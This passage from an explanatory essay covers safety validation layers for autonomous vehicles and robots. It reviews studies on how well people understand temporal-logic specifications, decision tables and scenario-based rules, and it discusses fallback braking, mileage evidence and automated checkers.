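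In the road test, the car drove a little over 150 miles in central San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 percent of the time. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how many of these interventions were necessary. The test was too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, at which the car would average only 0.7 collisions in 150 miles.

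### Rules over end-to-end networks

Newer driving systems often use an end-to-end network, which learns the whole task from sensor data to planned movement, but several developers put separate checks around it. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end system for most of the driving and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. The car offers driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible for it. For robotaxis, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes independent safety checks on its driving model Alpamayo.

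Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its network produces. The network also outputs explicit objects and road features, which give the checks more definite inputs than raw activations. But some of the information used for validation comes from the learned model itself, and Waymo does not specify how much of the layer is hand-written rules.

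Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, chooses between written rules and learning based on how clearly people can state a requirement. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, explains that the company writes firm traffic laws, such as stopping at red lights, into the system and has it learn the rest from expert drivers. For example, the system learns when to change lanes into a small gap. That decision depends on whether the other driver seems to be making room and how soon the exit is coming up, and no simple set of conditions gives the right answer. Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, also warns that companies that patch an end-to-end network with one check after another will end up with code that nobody can maintain. Katz made the same complaint about Python checks on DeepRM.

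*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a traffic-rule guard to an already trained network without changing the network. The guard reads what the network has recognised in the scene, determines which rules apply and restricts the driving command to what they allow. Task success rose by 15 percent. The guard can be attached to any network that makes this scene information available, but it inherits the network's mistakes.

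Alternatively, a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, could assess whether a trajectory is safe. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) avoids this approach because such models may respond slowly and describe things that are not there. It instead combines a knowledge graph, which stores facts and their relations, with a mathematical planner.

### When no trajectory passes

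A strict set of checks may reject every available trajectory. Scenario programs would then deadlock, but a moving car still needs an action. *Mosaic* (2026) checks trajectories from a learned planner and a rule-based one, and makes an emergency stop if both fail. *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes as a last resort. In both systems, this final action does not have to pass the checks that the other trajectories failed.

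The exemption prevents a deadlock, but it means the rules give the least assurance when the system has run out of good options. Braking also carries risk on a fast road with traffic close behind. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) tries to provide the missing assurance for robots by verifying in advance that a braking manoeuvre is safe from every state in which the robot is supposed to operate. If stopping fails, the robot backs up to the last position where it had a permitted action, then searches more candidate movements, and finally asks a person to take over.

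The same paper argues that developers should report how often a system uses each of these fallbacks alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. Companies have published few such figures. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing its safety processes and recommended them in March 2026. This is evidence about how the company organises its safety work, but the announcement gives no figures for missed hazards or unnecessary interventions.

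Mileage is stronger evidence because it includes hazards that nobody planned. Waymo reports well over 100 million driverless miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour, so Waymo has driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with people. Showing a fatality rate a thousand times lower would take about 30 billion miles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

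These miles test the network, sensors, maps and checks together, so they can't show how much the validation layer contributed. The crash rate could be the same whether the layer rejects a trajectory every minute or once a month. To measure the layer's contribution, a developer could record each rejected trajectory and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. This would give a count of false overrides and of the dangers the layer stopped. Missed hazards would be harder to count, because the log would contain no entry for an object the sensors never detected.

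## Whether people understand the rules they read

A log of rejected trajectories can help developers count false overrides, but it can't show whether anyone understood the rules behind them. That takes tests on readers, and the results depend on what the readers have to do. TurtleBot's two rules, the obstacle rule and the conservative rule that rejects improbable actions, can illustrate four different tasks:

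| Task | Example question | What the reader has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Following one rule | The distance ahead is 0.15. Does the obstacle rule block "forward"? | One rule, one situation |
| Predicting one case | The network also gives "right" a low probability. Which actions remain? | All the rules, one situation |
| Spotting a missing rule | Does any rule keep the robot off a staircase? | All the rules, and dangers they may not mention |
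| Judging a whole set safe | Can the robot ever have an accident? | All the rules, every situation |

A person can answer the question about 0.15 immediately without knowing whether the robot is safe. People who call rules "readable" seldom specify which of these tasks they mean.

### Following one rule

Even a single short rule can mislead trained readers if it refers to time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for requirements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including "always", "eventually", "until" and "after", which means "in the next step". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand it. Their main tests involved 57 students in a university logic course, 11 students from a later year and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal verification. One of the formulas described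 a panel of coloured lights:

Red => after(after(after(Red)))

The arrow means "if ... then", so the formula requires that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. The formula does not restrict any other step. If the light is off at the start, the formula is true whatever happens later. Four of the researchers and four of the 11 later students read it as if it began with "always". Each researcher saw only three of the five formulas in this part of the test, so about 17 of the 29 would have seen this one.

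The same mistake could be serious in a safety rule. "If an obstacle is near, brake in the next step" has to hold at every step, but without "always" the LTL version applies only at the first step.

Greenman and colleagues used three kinds of question, and the error rates differed greatly:

| Question | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sequence of events satisfy the formula? | 12% | 3% | 14% |
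| What does this formula mean in English? | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| How would you write this English sentence as a formula? | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The top row shows the share of answers that contained a misconception, and the other rows show the share that were wrong. People did best when checking a particular sequence and worst when writing a formula themselves.

Familiar words caused some of the errors. In LTL, "Red until Blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 later students overlooked this, perhaps because "stay here until help arrives" does not imply in English that help will come. Some students also wrote "after" between two conditions, as they would in a sentence, and the software accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the "after" operator "next_state" for the later class, which seemed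 to help.

All the students came from one university, and they answered without the tools engineers normally use to test formulas. But the formulas were much shorter than most real specifications.

### Predicting one case

To work out what a whole rule set will do in one situation, readers have to find the rules that apply and combine them, and the layout of the rules affects how well they do this. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions test weighted sums. People answered questions most accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and also preferred them.

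*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) gives more details of the same experiment. The participants were inexperienced, and larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. The participants also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as whether it supports a general statement, than to classify one case.

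Tables may have an advantage partly because the problems were small. A table that lists every combination of three yes-or-no conditions has eight rows, but with ten conditions it has 1,024. A designer can merge rows that have the same outcome, though this works poorly for rules such as parity, where the outcome depends on whether the number of true conditions is odd or even.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They invented rules for recommending meals and medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on existing knowledge. The rule sets had up to ten lines, and some lines defined new terms that other lines used. Participants had to work out the recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the result of that check.

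These are the estimated effects on the time needed for a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Defining concepts under their own names instead of writing them out in the rules | +7.9 s | +13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines, so line count is a poor measure of how hard a rule set is to use.

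Named concepts made the rules harder to follow, which is surprising because programmers usually name intermediate results to make code clearer. Nine short definitions can also replace the 512 clauses of a parity rule on ten signs, and most readers would surely prefer the definitions. But the concepts in this experiment were unfamiliar and short enough to write out in full. The experiment suggests that a new name has to save a good deal of text before it helps. It doesn't show how much, or whether a familiar term such as "empty slot" has the same effect.

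None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This is encouraging, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. In earlier trials, time pressure had made people much less accurate. The result therefore applies to careful readers with enough time, and a person supervising a moving robot may not have enough time.

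People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to work out a recommendation, and they usually made more mistakes. Engineers ask this sort of question when they want to know what would have prevented a false override.

Rules may also be harder to understand when their order matters. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates used rules from five learning methods to predict the outcomes of two cases. They were least accurate with an "else-if" list, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. The paper suggests that the ordering caused the errors, though the rules from the five methods also differed in content. This explanation fits Katz's complaint that precedence among Python checks is hard to follow.

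### Judging a whole set safe

Before approving a rule set, an engineer has to consider every behaviour it permits. Two experiments tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the operators of LTL. Its main operators are G, for "at every step in this period", and F, for "at some step in this period". For example, a robot that has to fetch a flag and bring it home might have this specification:

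F[0,20](at the flag) and F[0,30](at home)

The robot must be at the flag at some step from 0 to 20, and at home at some step from 0 to 30. A robot that starts at home meets the second requirement at step 0, so it can go to the flag and stay there. Changing the second period to [21,30] forces it to return. A reader who imagines a sensible robot could easily miss the problem, because that robot would have come back anyway.

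In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people problems of this kind. Each problem showed a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding red opponents that did not move. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. Everyone received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then answered 30 problems and earned money for each correct answer.

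The specifications came in three formats. One was the raw formula, another an indented English translation, and the third a decision tree.

On average, people answered 45 percent of the questions correctly. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but the average is uncertain by only about five points either way. Choosing among the three answers at random would score 33 percent, while approving every specification without reading it would score about 50 percent, because half of them were valid.

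People tended to make the more dangerous error of accepting unsafe specifications. They were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, though they judged valid specifications correctly more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a single losing plan is enough to make a specification unsafe. They also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found a similar pattern, with people having more trouble recognising that a sequence broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

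Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. A colleague therefore could not use their confidence to decide which of their approvals to check again.

The English translation did not produce significantly better answers than the formula, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. Participants still preferred the translation, which is a reason for caution about preference studies such as the one on AutoSpec, in which practitioners rated rules highly without having to predict what the rules would do.

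People did not make significantly more errors on longer specifications either, though there was a slight trend in the expected direction. The specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, and within this range, shortening one would apparently not have helped people much in judging it.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable or made similar claims. Three of the papers cited research on people to support the claim, and none tested it on readers.

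A defender of readable rules could reply that most of these participants were members of the public, who had only a short tutorial and were playing an unfamiliar game. Engineers who know their robot and have more at stake might do better, and Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to working conditions. Many override rules are also simpler than the specifications in the study. TurtleBot's obstacle rule, for example, involves no time periods, though scenarios that count steps or wait for events are closer to what the participants had to read. But the specifications in the study were themselves simple compared with those that most mobile robots need.

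### Practice with examples

If people approve unsafe rules because they stop looking after finding one good plan, making them explore more plans might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simpler game and only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications.

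One group only gave answers. The other two had to draw plans on the map first, a form of active learning. They needed three winning plans that met a specification to approve it, or one losing plan that met it to reject it. For one of these two groups, software blocked any plan that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Plans without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
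| Plans with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of ten points. Drawing plans also did not make people's confidence a better predictor of whether they were right. All three groups did better than chance, but Hurley and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for most practical uses. The scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 45 percent, because that experiment had three possible answers.

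Without feedback, 34 percent of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to meet, so many people had misunderstood what it allowed. But people could understand a specification and still misjudge whether it was safe. On unsafe specifications, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn plans that met the specification. They had found three good plans and missed the bad one. Some people correctly rejected an unsafe specification because of a losing plan that the specification ruled out, so the accuracy figures overstate how well people understood the rules.

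One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and look for a way to let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or testing lawyers and auditors, who already do this for a living.

### Spotting a missing rule

A specification that permits a losing plan lacks some constraint, so people who approved one overlooked that gap. But the participants knew exactly which dangers to look for, because the game's rules listed them. They also only had to give a verdict, not say what was missing.

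The closest evidence on gaps comes from an older study, summarised by Siu and colleagues, of another formal language called Z. Students in a course on specification correctly interpreted Z's symbols 89 percent of the time, its logical implications 79 percent of the time, and incomplete operations, which leave some cases undefined, 63 percent of the time.

Gaps are probably even harder to find outside a classroom. Readers can check what each written rule does, but nothing in the text points them to a missing one. Vitelli and colleagues' car had no rule about driving close to oncoming traffic, so anyone reading its checks would have had to think of that danger on their own.

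Researchers could measure this skill directly by deleting one rule from a complete set and asking readers to describe a danger that the set no longer covers. *LPG* similarly deleted policy clauses to test language models. If readers succeeded with short sets and failed with long ones, that would be much better evidence about a useful length than counts of lines or symbols.

### Whether scenarios come naturally

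Supporters of scenario-based modeling argue that scenarios are easier to understand because people naturally describe behaviour that way. *Evaluating Live Sequence Charts as a Programming Technique for Non-programmers* (Gordon and Harel, 2012) presents some early evidence. Live sequence charts are diagrams of scenarios, with a vertical line for each object and arrows for the messages between objects. They can specify what may happen, what must happen and what must never happen. An engineer can create a chart by drawing it, demonstrating the behaviour on a mock-up of the system, or typing a restricted form of English, such as "when the user clicks the c-button, the light state changes to on".

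Ten programmers with two to ten years of Java experience added simple game rules to a program, using both the charts and Java. The two methods took similar amounts of time. Most participants preferred typing English to the other ways of making charts and to writing Java, and they felt it was quicker.

This only weakly supports the claim about override rules. All ten participants had already taken a course that covered the charts, and not everyone finished both versions. Gordon and Harel did not ask them to run their programs, so errors were hard to count. The participants also wrote scenarios but did not have to interpret anyone else's. Their preference may be for typing English, which a language not based on scenarios could also allow. Gordon and Harel treat the idea that scenarios are natural for non-programmers as a hypothesis for a later experiment.

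*Scenario-Based Programming, Usability-Oriented Perception* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues) studied how programmers think about a system as they build it. Programmers tended to take an outside view and consider how people would use the system when they worked with live sequence charts, and thought more about implementation when they worked with a language that describes each object's internal behaviour. If this holds for override rules, writing them as scenarios could help engineers think about what a robot must not do to the people around it. But the finding comes from a qualitative analysis of programmers at work, and doesn't show that anyone would read the finished rules correctly.

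Katz's claim that scenarios are easier to understand than Python checks is plausible but untested, because the comprehension test on engineering students did not include Python. People had trouble with "until" and "after" even though those words look natural, so the natural look of scenarios is not enough to support the claim.

### Leaving the judgement to a checker

Advocates of formal rules have a good answer to the poor scores in the STL experiments, which is that people don't need to judge a whole rule set if a computer can. In the capture-the-flag game, a program could search for a plan that meets the specification but loses, and unlike the participants, it wouldn't stop after finding one that wins. The same kind of search finds deadlocks among Katz's scenarios. On this view, a formal language is valuable mainly because a machine can check rules written in it, and people only need to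 understand individual rules well enough to write and repair them.

This is convincing for dangers that someone has already defined, but a person still has to decide whether the checker is testing the right property. Hurley and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests a system against stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether the system does what people need. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. Winning their game is easy to define, but it stood in for intentions that are much harder to formalise, such as watching out for cyclists.

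Writing the property is also where people make the most mistakes. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a robot always stops when an obstacle is near, and writes

near => after(stopped)

Without "always", the property covers only the first step. If nothing is near the robot when it starts, the property is true of every run, even those where the robot later hits a wall. The checker would correctly report that the property holds, and the engineer would take this as proof of safety.

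Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool gives no warning if the property and the system contain the same mistake. This happened with Yu and colleagues' airline agent, where the rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades as the agent.

A more promising approach is to have the computer search all the possibilities and have people judge individual examples. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people plans that only just satisfy a specification. STL makes these plans easy to identify because it can measure how narrowly a plan passes. If a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from an opponent, the margin of a run is the smallest distance between them, in metres, minus 1. A run in which the robot gets as close as 1.1 metres has a margin of 0.1. If a person finds that run alarming, the limit is probably too low.

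*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing the formula by hand. The user labels runs as acceptable or not. In one example, a robot may pick up an item and then deliver it, but may not do both in the same step. The program discards every formula that contradicts a label. It then finds a run that satisfies some of the remaining formulas but not others, and the user labels that run too. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining formulas, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million.

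With this method, people judge one run at a time, which should be much easier than judging a whole specification. They may still mislabel a run, and one mistake can eliminate the correct formula. The questions are also limited to events in the program's vocabulary. If the runs record only pickups and deliveries, no question will cover whether the robot is allowed to knock someone over on the way.
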